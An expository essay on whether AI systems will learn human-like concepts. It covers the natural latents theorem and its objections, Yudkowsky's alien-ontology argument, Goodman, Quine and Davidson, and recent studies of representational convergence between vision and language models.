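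In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) describe working through the proof for about 20 hours, hoping to improve the bound, and finding that it was wrong because the error in one step could grow without limit. They still thought the conjecture was true. In a computer search over small examples, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

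In August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof in *Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. He spent about a month using large language models to develop it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lorell considered the proof too ugly to write out in prose and hadn't gone over all of it himself. Another researcher, who had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture, confirmed that the proof covers that version too.

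The new proof guarantees a deterministic latent with at most 1,771 times the total error of the stochastic one. Later that month, contributors reported reducing the constant to 698 and then 96, and showing that it can't be lower than 1.948. If the stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a constant of 96 allows an error of 0.96 bits in the deterministic one, a guarantee that would be nearly useless for a yes-or-no concept. A constant of 2 would allow only 0.02 bits. The translation theorem doesn't depend on these results, because it is about deterministic latents, but the conjecture affects how often the theorem applies.

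### Why the world might contain natural latents

Wentworth's older Telephone theorem helps explain where natural latents might come from. It is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. Suppose the message is a single yes or no, and each player has a 1% chance of mishearing it. After 100 players, the last answer matches the first about 57% of the time. After 300, the figure is about 50.1%, so the message is practically lost. It survives indefinitely only if the chance of an error falls to zero along the line.

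The theorem covers any chain of variables M0, M1, M2 and so on, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The amount of information about M0 can't increase from one step to the next or fall below zero, so it must level off. Chan, Lang and Jenner, in *Natural Abstractions*, turned Wentworth's sketch into a full proof. For each step n there is a summary fn(Mn) that keeps all the information Mn contains about M0, and these summaries converge to a fixed quantity. Wentworth concludes that in the long run information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost, and that only quantities exactly equal at both ends can carry it. Examples are the energy and the number of molecules in a sealed, insulated flask of gas.

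Chan, Lang and Jenner think the theorem is narrower than this summary suggests, because it describes the limit of an infinitely long chain, while most concepts, like that of a gear's speed, matter only at moderate distances. Natural latents avoid part of this objection. Wentworth and Lorell consider a system that runs for a finite number of steps, during which some features almost certainly stay the same and the rest become thoroughly scrambled. The stable features are then an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. But this result requires a clear gap between the features that last and those that don't. A face or a friendship changes gradually, so it isn't obvious that everyday concepts like these have such a gap.

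### Two objections to the mathematics

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the translation may be impossible to find or use. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that information theory ignores how information is encoded. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stores a version of Alice's latent variable scrambled by such a function, his model contains all the information that hers does, and her variable is a function of his. Yet calculating hers from his could take her the lifetime of the universe. The encrypting agent that Wentworth imagined would satisfy the theorem and remain unreadable. His argument that training is unlikely to produce such an agent may well be right, but it isn't part of the theorem. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest that a complete theory would have to cover how minds represent their abstractions,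 perhaps with a version of information theory that accounts for limits on computation.

They also object that the answer depends on how we divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall, though which side varies. If the parts are the two particles' positions, we can tell the side from either part, so the side is redundant information. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by their midpoint and the distance from one to the other. We can then tell the side from the midpoint but not from the distance, so the side is no longer redundant. Both descriptions are complete, and it is unclear which is right.

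Wentworth had told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he was less confident in his specific definitions of redundant information than in most of his other claims. He also had an unpublished version of the Telephone theorem that didn't need the chain, though it still required a choice of variables. The 2025 theorem requires one too, since it assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations in the same way. This assumption seems mild for two towns or two regions of a gas, because creatures that move through space have good reason to treat separate places as separate parts. It is stronger for something like an economy, which one agent might divide into people and another into transactions.

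### What the theorem leaves open

Nobody knows how many natural latents the real world contains, or how many human concepts are among them. A reviewer of Wentworth and Lorell's first full account of the mathematics lists this as an open question, along with how to pick out the variables X1 and X2 from a general stream of data. But the reviewer thinks natural latents should be common wherever observations repeat, because what nearly identical events have in common is redundant across them.

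The theorem on natural latents can show that a concept will translate, but not whether it is worth translating, and there may be too many concepts that translate. In the discussion of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, one commenter expects agents to have an endless hierarchy of latent variables, almost all of them unimportant to people. A reply suggests ranking them by how much of the world they cover. The features that cats share are natural across all the cats on Earth, while one cat's genome is natural only across that cat's cells, so the shared features are more likely to matter to any given agent. The commenter objects that the shared features may not be what matters most about cats, since the important thing for a mouse is to avoid the cat every time.

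An agent might also fail to use the natural latents that exist. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that it usually will use them. A natural latent is the smallest sufficient summary, which helps a mind that has to pass information through a narrow channel. It can also be checked in several places, which helps a mind that can't trust any single observation. But an agent with plenty of computing power may not need the summary. The reviewer imagines one that replaces the concept of a tree with a complete classification of the kinds of tree. It would still have all the information in "tree", but a person looking for that concept inside the agent might have to reconstruct it.

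How an agent learns can matter as well as what it has to predict. Ziyin and Chuang studied a simple type of neural network and found that most of the best possible solutions to the training problem do not share representations, although the usual training method reliably finds ones that do. In that model, the training method produces the agreement. The theorem doesn't cover this because it compares finished models, regardless of how they were trained.

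The largest gap concerns agents whose predictions differ. Two agents rarely have the same data, and if Alice has seen things that Bob hasn't, he may lack the latent variables he needs to understand her reports. A commenter on Wentworth's post compares this to explaining the post to a cat, which might trust you completely that the post is important but doesn't know what reading is.

An AI that predicts much better than people would differ from them in the same way, though the theorem would still apply to everything they agree about. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to a change of scientific theory. Newton's theory of gravity predicts the motion of most planets almost perfectly, so any later theory that explains the same motions must contain Newton's concepts, provided that they are natural latents over those motions. The theorem doesn't guarantee a counterpart for concepts that people use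 only where their predictions are bad. For example, chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance thought to escape from the fuel. A chemist who predicts that a burning metal will get lighter disagrees with one who expects it to get heavier, and the second chemist needn't have any variable corresponding to phlogiston.

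## Why might an AI's concepts be alien to people?

Similar pressures make shared concepts likely, and the theorem on natural latents guarantees a translation for some of them, but neither covers everything people care about. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects the gaps to be large. His best-known statement of this is item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He writes that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use, and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was the 2020 language model GPT-3. He thought that even if researchers could interpret the numbers inside it, they would probably find nothing that translates well into human thinking.

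Yudkowsky doesn't think that learning from human text, as GPT-3 did, guarantees human concepts. In item 32 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", he argues that words trace only the surface of human thought, and that the processes underneath never appear in any dataset. A recipe, for example, records what the cook did but not how she could tell that the sauce was ready. A system that learns to write recipes has to fill that gap in its own way. Predicting recipes very well does give a system some reason to work out what cooks notice, and Yudkowsky allows that a powerful one might contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", but he doesn't think it would then be thinking as humans do.

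### Predictive, practical and reflective concepts

In a June 2024 comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky takes a milder view. He expects that the more a concept's definition depends on the thinker, the less likely an AI is to share it. An AI would therefore be more likely to share our concept of an electron, which has the same charge whoever measures it, than our concept of "easy to understand".

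Concepts about action depend partly on what the agent can do. A flight of stairs is a way up for most people but a barrier for a robot on wheels. Even "chair" is partly such a concept, because chairs are for sitting on. Most AIs cannot sit, so although they could learn which objects people sit on, they would have little use for the concept in their own actions.

Reflective concepts, such as "easy to understand", are especially likely to differ between people and an AI, because their boundaries depend on the thinker's internal workings as well as on the environment. Suppose a theorem has two proofs, one a page of geometry and the other ten thousand lines of separate cases. People find the first easier because they can keep only a few things in mind at once and get tired. A computer might check the second in a fraction of a second and have trouble with the diagram in the first. An AI might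 therefore draw the line between easy and hard proofs in a different place. Or it might not draw that line at all, and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, or only by whether it can predict them. However, "easy to understand" may be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI's concepts.

Reflective concepts can be hard to recognize, because most people treat the concept's boundary as a feature of the world. One commenter listed "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Another disagreed about "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest might say that two people were never married, while their neighbour says that they were. Who seems right depends on how much weight one gives to religion and to law.

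One objection to these arguments is that people are part of an AI's environment. One critic argues that a person could learn what an extraterrestrial species finds easy to understand without using the mental processes people use to reflect on themselves. Similarly, a primary-school teacher can predict that long division will be too hard for her class, though she finds it easy. On this view, "easy for people to understand" is a predictive concept about people, and an AI that writes textbooks would need it.

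This objection shows that an AI could represent a reflective human concept, but not that it would use the concept in its own reasoning. The concept is also harder for an AI to apply than for us. A person can find out whether a proof is easy by trying to read it, whereas the AI needs an accurate model of human memory, attention and fatigue. Any error in that model becomes an error in the concept. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, which would make this difficulty apply to them too.

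Another commenter asked why two people with different brains don't face the same problem. The reply was that human brains share nearly the same architecture, so the difference between people and AIs is one of degree. Yudkowsky doesn't say how large a difference would be too much.

It isn't clear how much Yudkowsky has changed his mind since 2022. In the preamble on MIRI's website, he says he isn't particularly happy with the list, so item 33 may be blunter than his considered view. But he kept it in the May 2025 edition, a year after the milder comment. Wentworth thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien ontologies. Yudkowsky guesses that more of their disagreement is about whether training can aim an AI at a concept it already has, though Wentworth doesn't expect current training methods to do that reliably either.

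### Goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game in which two players with the same senses and memory limits would probably form unrelated concepts because their goals differ. Both players see the same six-by-six board, and each can move a cursor and flip the square under it between black and white. Player A scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. Player B scores a point for every white square on the outer rim and every black square in the four-by-four block inside it. If both have to use short programs, A will probably sort the squares into top and bottom, and B into rim and middle. Each half of the board contains ten rim squares and eight middle ones, so knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim.

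Nobody would have invented the concept of a pawn except to play chess or something like it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* calls such concepts specialized and predicts that an AGI will invent many of them for activities people have never thought about.

A defender of natural abstraction replied that the hypothesis is about agents under pressure to become generally capable, which the two players are not. A generally capable agent needs nearly all the natural concepts in its environment, whatever its goals. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they came to need both concepts as their abilities grew. The defender accepts that if generally capable agents with different goals failed to converge on the same concepts, that would clearly refute the hypothesis.

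Another reader changed the game so that A and B play on the same board. A now has to learn about the rim to predict which squares B will flip. Similarly, an AI that shares a world with people has a reason to learn concepts that serve only human goals.

The critique anticipates this response with the example of honeybees, which dance to tell one another where to find nectar. People can learn what the dance means, but it took years of study by scientists who particularly wanted to know. The critique argues that an AI that learns human concepts only by studying people does not converge on them naturally. This is fair for arbitrary agents, but it matters less for an early AGI trained on human text. The goal argument is also much stronger for pawns than for distance or weight, which an agent needs for almost any goal.

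The critique reports a suggestion that there might be a general law under which small changes in an agent's goals would change its concepts only slightly, and only an enormous difference in goals would change most of them. Its author knew of no work that had tried to prove this.

### Scale and coarse-graining

The favourite example of natural abstraction is the gas in a flask. Physicists describe the gas by a few quantities, grouping its many molecular arrangements into broader states, a process they call coarse-graining. Some critics argue that nature doesn't determine how to group the arrangements, so even this example depends on human choices.

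Entropy is an example of this problem. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula is S = k log W, where k is a constant and W is the number of molecular arrangements that fit the overall state of a gas. In classical physics, position and momentum vary continuously, so W would be infinite. To get a finite number, physicists divide this range into small cells and count those, but classical physics doesn't specify the size of a cell. Each molecule has three coordinates of position and three of momentum, so halving the width of the cells along all six multiplies the number of cells per molecule by 2^6, or 64, and adds six bits per molecule to the entropy. If we track the exact probability of every arrangement in an isolated gas, the entropy never changes, and it increases only when we blur the description into cells.

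This choice is fairly harmless because smaller cells add the same six bits per molecule to a hot gas and a cold one, and an engineer needs only the difference between the two figures. In quantum mechanics, Planck's constant also sets a natural cell size, so physicists can give a definite figure of about 23 bits per molecule for hydrogen.

A more serious difference could come from which quantities an AI keeps track of. The physicist E. T. Jaynes imagined two kinds of argon that no known test can tell apart, with a partition between them. When someone removes the partition, the gases mix, but every available measurement stays the same, so observers conclude that the entropy hasn't changed. Later, a chemist discovers a substance that dissolves only one kind. She can now say that the mixing increased the entropy and wasted an opportunity to get useful work out of the gases. Both descriptions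 are correct, given what each observer can measure and control. An AI with better instruments might likewise need concepts for distinctions that nobody has noticed. The chemist can still use the old concepts, though. She can calculate the pressure, and she can recover the earlier description by ignoring the difference between the two kinds.

The critics also point out that temperature corresponds to no single microscopic property. In a gas like argon it reflects the average energy of moving atoms, but the radiation inside a hot oven also has a temperature, and it contains no atoms. They conclude that temperature is a useful summary at our scale, not a division in nature. One could as easily conclude the opposite, because a gas and the radiation around it exchange energy until their temperatures are equal. The concept therefore predicts the behaviour of both, even though they are made of different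 things.

The critics see physics as a patchwork of theories for different scales, without smooth transitions between them. At everyday scales, we can treat light as rays. But when the inside of a cup focuses sunlight into a bright curve, the ray theory predicts infinite brightness along the curve, while the wave theory predicts finite brightness, with fine fringes beside the curve. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that we need both theories to understand such patterns, because the rays explain where the curve is and the waves explain the fringes. An AI that learned only from data at one scale might have no concepts for another scale, or for the border between them.

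On this view, concepts depend on the size and speed of the things an agent deals with, not on what kind of mind it has. An AI that runs a power station or treats patients has to work at the same scales as engineers and doctors. Its data will probably come mostly from those scales too, since ordinary cameras record roughly the band of light that people see. An AI that studies proteins or galaxies may well form concepts with no everyday counterpart, as human specialists do.

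### More computing power

People summarize because they can't remember or calculate everything. In the game with 36 squares, a player with no memory limit could store a separate rule for every square and score perfectly without any concept of the top half.

In weather forecasting, more computing power has already made one human summary, the front, unnecessary for prediction. Forecasters explain the weather with fronts, which are the boundaries between masses of warm and cold air. The physics-based computer models they rely on have no variable for a front. These models can divide the atmosphere into hundreds of millions of cells and calculate the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each. Fronts are still easy to find in the output because the temperature changes sharply across them, and the models still use temperature and pressure, which are also summaries.

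Doing without summaries would be far harder. In general, an exact quantum description of n particles, each with two possible states, takes 2^n numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer wouldn't have to write out all these numbers, but it would still need roughly one component for every particle it simulated, so it couldn't simulate a world larger than itself. The defender of natural abstraction who replied to *Abstractions are not Natural* concedes that an agent could in principle model the world without natural abstractions, but argues that it would need exponentially more computation or far more data. The defender therefore expects nearly all highly capable systems to use natural abstractions.

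*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers less extreme cases. Nobody would calculate the path of a cannonball from quantum mechanics, because classical mechanics takes much less computation. The need to save computation therefore often favours familiar concepts. But an advanced concept can also save effort, as when a mathematician recognizes that a hard problem is an instance of something she already understands. The effort of inventing new concepts also matters less as an AI gets more computing power. Such an AI would still summarize, but its summaries might be too large for people. It could easily use a concept with a thousand interacting parts that we couldn't keep in mind, even if we understood every part.

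### Grue and natural kinds

These arguments assume that different concepts can fit the same data. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a famous example in the 1950s. A thing is "grue" if it is first examined before a certain date, say the start of 2100, and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two claims disagree about emeralds first examined in 2100 or later.

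Whether the definition of "grue" mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date alone doesn't justify rejecting it. Goodman also defined "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if first examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise. Goodman preferred "green" because it is better entrenched, which means that people have used it in many successful predictions.

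Entrenchment would favour "green" for an AI that learns from human text, but not for an arbitrary agent. A physical argument applies to more agents. A simple light sensor can detect green without a clock, while a device that detects grue also needs data on the date and the stone's history. Green should therefore be easier to detect for most learners built from ordinary parts. Because this argument depends on how learners are built, it supports Goodman's point that data alone don't determine concepts.

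"Grue" is also easy to translate, since its definition fits in a sentence. But people might mistranslate an AI's word for it as "green", and examining emeralds before 2100 would not reveal the mistake.

Quine discussed Goodman's puzzle in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969). A natural kind is a group of things that belong together independently of human purposes. The usual examples are electrons and the chemical elements. Quine argued that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, because they couldn't learn from experience without one. He attributed how well this sense fits the world to natural selection, since animals whose expectations keep failing tend to die before they reproduce.

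Training shapes an AI much as natural selection shaped us, by changing whatever leads to bad predictions. But both processes correct only the errors that come up. Quine observed that our inborn sense of similarity is dominated by colour, which helps us find food but is unimportant in fundamental science. An AI that faced other tasks might start with a different sense of similarity and later revise it, as biologists did when they stopped classifying whales as fish.

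In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher of machine learning Freiesleben (2023) connects Quine's idea to neural networks. If networks developed the same kinds as people, he argues, this would suggest that people also get their concepts from solving prediction problems, rather than from an inborn ability to find natural kinds. But he speculates that many more concepts are useful for prediction than the ones people use. For example, a network might distinguish sweaters from shoes by a texture typical of sweaters, which people ignore.

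### Could an ontology be completely untranslatable?

Goodman and Quine give reasons to think that concepts can differ, but not that they can differ completely. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a completely different set of concepts makes no sense. To say that a creature has concepts we could never translate, we would need to know that it has beliefs, many of them true. But we find out what a creature believes by matching what it says and does to things we could say ourselves. If we could never find a match, Davidson argued, we would have no reason to call its noises a language.

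Davidson thought that partial differences in concepts require a background of agreement. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. Your companion may have misjudged its position, or may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can work out which only if you assume that he is right about most other things. Davidson concluded that no sharp line separates a difference in concepts from a difference in opinion.

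Thomas Nagel objected that something may exist even if we could never understand it. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. Much of modern science would be beyond them but still true, and other minds might be as far beyond ours as ours are beyond theirs. Davidson's argument is also mainly about language, whereas an AI can show that it understands something by what it does. If a system reliably designs strong new alloys, it must be tracking something about metals, whether or not anyone can interpret the system. It probably has to track at least some of the differences between metals that metallurgists do, which gives some support to a weaker version of Davidson's conclusion.

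A reader of Yudkowsky's comment argued that an AI with a completely untranslatable ontology couldn't learn about electrons from human books, because it wouldn't understand the books or their equations. It would have to rediscover science by experiment, which takes time however fast it thinks. It would also be bad at manipulating people. An early AGI that makes good use of human writing therefore can't be completely alien.

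Davidson's argument counts against a literal reading of item 33, but neither Yudkowsky's later comment nor the unrelated outcome requires an AI's concepts to be completely untranslatable. A translation might exist but be too long or too brittle to use, and Davidson's argument does little to rule this out.

A translation of human concepts into an AI's concepts could be any length. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth describes an extreme case in which a faithful translation would be too long to fit inside the AI. He calls this an oversimplification, and thinks the real worry is that the translation would be long, so builders would need great precision to instil it. Suppose they could convey it only by answering yes-or-no questions. Each answer provides at most one bit, so a translation of a million bits would take at least a million answers, or about 12 days at one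 answer per second. A translation of a trillion bits would take more than 31,000 years. But if the AI had already worked out the translation in order to predict people, its builders would only have to pick it out, which could take far fewer answers.

Two agents can agree about nearly everything that has happened so far and still differ about new cases. A worst case would be an AI that somehow had enough computing power to model the world as quantum fields. Its builders train it to match a philosopher's spoken verdicts on plans. She is in the room throughout the training, so the AI can succeed by predicting the sound waves near her mouth, without any concept of her opinion. Later it has to judge plans when she isn't there. The quantity it learned to predict still has a value, but that value may have nothing to do with what she would have said.

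One critic of this example replied that an AI that predicts a philosopher's words in many situations must become very good at extracting her opinions from its model of her. This makes the AI more likely to learn the right concept. But training can correct the AI only where she has given a verdict, and both concepts predict the same verdicts there.

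## Do different AI models learn the same representations?

The arguments for alien concepts are mostly about AIs that nobody has built yet. Researchers can't settle them by studying existing models, but they can check whether models with different designs and training data form the same concepts. The universality hypothesis in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work inside, is that different networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal features. The clearest support comes from image classifiers, whose early layers usually contain detectors for edges at various angles. But edges are very simple, and it is harder to tell whether two networks share anything like the concept of a dog.

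### How to compare two models

A model represents each input as a list of numbers. One model may use 768 numbers for a photograph and another 4,096, and the first number in one list needn't correspond to the first in the other. Researchers therefore usually compare relations between inputs, such as which photographs have similar representations in each model.

A common measure of how similar two models' representations are is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Suppose both models process the same 1,024 photographs, one of which shows a beagle. We list the ten photographs whose representations are closest to the beagle's in the first model, and do the same for the second. If three photographs appear on both lists, the beagle photograph scores 0.3. The models' overall score is the average over all the photographs. If the two sets of representations were unrelated, each photograph on the first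 list would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of being on the second, so the expected score would be about 0.01.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all 523,776 pairs of photographs. For each model, we make a table of the similarity between every two photographs and adjust it so that each row and column averages zero. If K and L are the adjusted tables, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other.

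These measures can disagree. A metro diagram keeps neighbouring stations together but enlarges the crowded centre and shrinks the suburbs. Its similarity to a street map would probably be high by neighbour overlap and lower by CKA.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of the world. It compares images and sentences to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners know the world only by the shadows it casts on a wall.

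Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models by neighbour overlap on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while those of weak models varied more. They then gave language models the captions of Wikipedia images and vision models the images. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. They left open whether this reflected strong agreement obscured by noise or large remaining differences.

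They also describe an ideal case in which convergence is certain. Suppose a learner sets the similarity of two things to the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance predicts. If forks and plates occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is log₂ 8 = 3. The learner gets the same similarities from photographs as from sentences, provided that each event in the world corresponds to exactly one photograph and one sentence.

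Real data don't meet this condition. Many photographs fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and no photograph clearly expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest two models can converge only as far as their data contain the same information, and found that more detailed captions increased the overlap. Agreement between models about dogs is therefore weak evidence that they agree about abstract ideas or values.

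### Does the trend survive a correction for chance?

Larger models can seem to agree more just because they are larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. When representations contain many numbers relative to the number of items, even unrelated representations can get a high CKA score. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. With 24 layers in one model and 32 in the other, this is the highest of 768 scores, which is likely to be higher by chance than the highest of 100.

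Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by pairing each image with a random caption and rerunning the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and set the new zero at the score that only about 5% of the random pairings exceed. If that threshold is 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. The correlation between the score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

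This comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two with a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items, then counts how many of the 1,023 links two models share. After calibration, this score also generally rose with model size, and it closely tracked neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs (rank correlation 0.968).

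You and colleagues next gave a shared link less weight if its length differed between the models. When a 10% difference in length reduced the weight to about 0.39, the local and global measures kept between 35% and 39% of the original agreement. When the rule was ten times stricter, they kept less than 6%. A stricter rule can only lower the score, but the increase in the score with model size also flattened. The researchers found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models, and concluded that models share local and global structure but that the distances match much less closely.

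In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) question both studies. They point out that the shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the global measure mostly reflects neighbour overlap. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but it was unclear whether larger models shared more of them.

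They object to how Gröger and colleagues account for the search for the best-matching layers. For CKA, the chance score is roughly the number of independent directions in which the representations vary, divided by the number of items. For 1,024 items, it is about 0.1 with 100 directions and 0.4 with 400. The layers with the highest chance score set the calibration threshold, even if other layers match best. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has a raw score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.35. Calibration reverses their order, giving the small model 0.38 and the larger one 0.31.

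Shi and colleagues measured how closely CKA followed model size in four families of language models, before and after this calibration:

| Language models | Rank correlation with size, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. The calibration method may therefore have made the global trend disappear, so global convergence remains an open question.

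Their own evidence is also limited. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. At the middle layer, scaling the representations in another standard way reversed the BLOOMZ trend for both CKA and neighbour overlap. If a choice this minor can reverse a trend, then whether a trend appears in one set of tests shows little about whether more capable AIs will share concepts.

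### Coarse categories and fine detail

Most of these results come from the same 1,024 captioned images. Two models may pick the same neighbours for a picture of a car because so small a collection contains few other cars. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in up to 15 million images and captions. There, a vision model might find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

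The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. This is far above chance, which would give less than one in a million, but the two models' neighbours almost never matched. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. They conclude that these models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

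Shi and colleagues reply that the ten nearest neighbours are much closer in a larger collection, so the fall is at least partly due to a change of scale. They found a similar fall, from 0.091 to 0.0085, when they increased a collection from 256 images to 16,384. But the score hardly changed for pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting points. Identical representations would agree at every scale, so the reply explains why the score falls but doesn't show that the models agree on details.

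Captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, which might explain why vision and language models don't agree more. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, and vision and language models still agreed less than two vision models did. The researchers also checked 55 language models, including recent ones, against the original trend. Recent models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and general knowledge no longer aligned better with vision models, though the trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction.

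The choice of data and training method can also increase agreement between models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that learned from the text attached to 940 million web images. It scored 0.184 for alignment with vision models, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154. This resembles the shareable outcome, because these choices produced agreement that size alone had not.

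If models share broad categories, they may be representing the same attributes. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that a model represents an object approximately as a weighted sum of its attributes. It might represent a lemon as the sum of "fruit", "yellow" and "sour". Two models with the same attributes could both place a lemon close to a lime, but at different distances because one gives colour more weight. Bangachev and colleagues broke each representation into a few active features and found that these features often matched better between vision and language models than the full representations did.

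They also found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn each passage into a single list of numbers, agreed more about common words than rare ones. The disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as with ordinary sampling error, so a word used a hundredth as often would have about ten times the disagreement. Models may therefore agree least about the concepts people rarely write about.

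### Translating from one model to another

A more direct test is whether one model can use another's representations. Huh and colleagues review experiments in which researchers joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a simple learned conversion. The combined network often worked well, so their representations must have been compatible. But learning the conversion usually requires examples that show which representations correspond.

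Jha and colleagues (2025) translated between text-embedding models without examples of the same text represented by both. This is a little like matching two maps without place names by the shapes of their coastlines. Their method trains one translator in each direction and requires that a representation translated there and back match the original. Many bad translators would pass that test, so the translations must also resemble the target model's usual representations. The method can work only if the two models arrange their representations similarly. Koepke and colleagues object that such successes come from restricted settings, like image datasets with only 100 categories, and don't extend to realistic collections of images and text.

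Researchers can also test translation between models by its effects. For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds the change in a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The changes for different words form similar patterns in different models, so a single rotation approximately translates one model's set into another's. When the researchers rotated a word's change from a text-only model and added it to a vision–language model's representation of one image region, that model named a different object there. This shows that the translated representation affects behaviour, which similarity scores alone can't show. But a vision–language model also learns from text, so the two models are less independent than a pure vision model and a pure language model would be.

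### Same answers, different methods?

Two networks may give the same answers by different methods. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that reproduces a network's outputs from one that also matches its internal steps. This difference is easier to study in small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2.

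*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong and colleagues, describes two methods that such networks seemed to use. Both place the numbers around a circle. In the "clock" method, the network adds the angles, as we do when we start at 9 and move forward five hours to reach 2. In the "pizza" method, it finds the point halfway between the two numbers. The halfway point of any pair that adds up to 2 is on the line through 1 and 7, so the line gives the answer. The halfway point between 9 and 5 lies towards 7, for example, and the one between 12 and 2 lies towards 1. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 10 and 4, because their halfway point is the centre, which lies on every line. Real networks combine several circles with the numbers in different orders, so one circle can make up for another's weak cases.

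McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the apparently different solutions are versions of one method. Each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers, and the network combines the groups' results. Similarly, if we know that a number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. Whether the networks use the same method therefore depends partly on how abstractly we describe what they do.

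The details of training can determine whether networks agree at all, as in the network that Ziyin and Chuang studied. Shi and colleagues trained a very simple network to compress data and reconstruct it. Such a network can stretch its internal representation in one direction and undo the stretch in its last step without changing the output. They trained many copies from different random settings, on separate samples from the same source, and compared 48 pairs at each sample size. With ordinary training, no pair agreed closely on neighbours or distances at any sample size. When they added a small penalty for large weights, a common practice, the copies agreed reliably once each had at least 4,096 training examples.

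### What agreement between models can show

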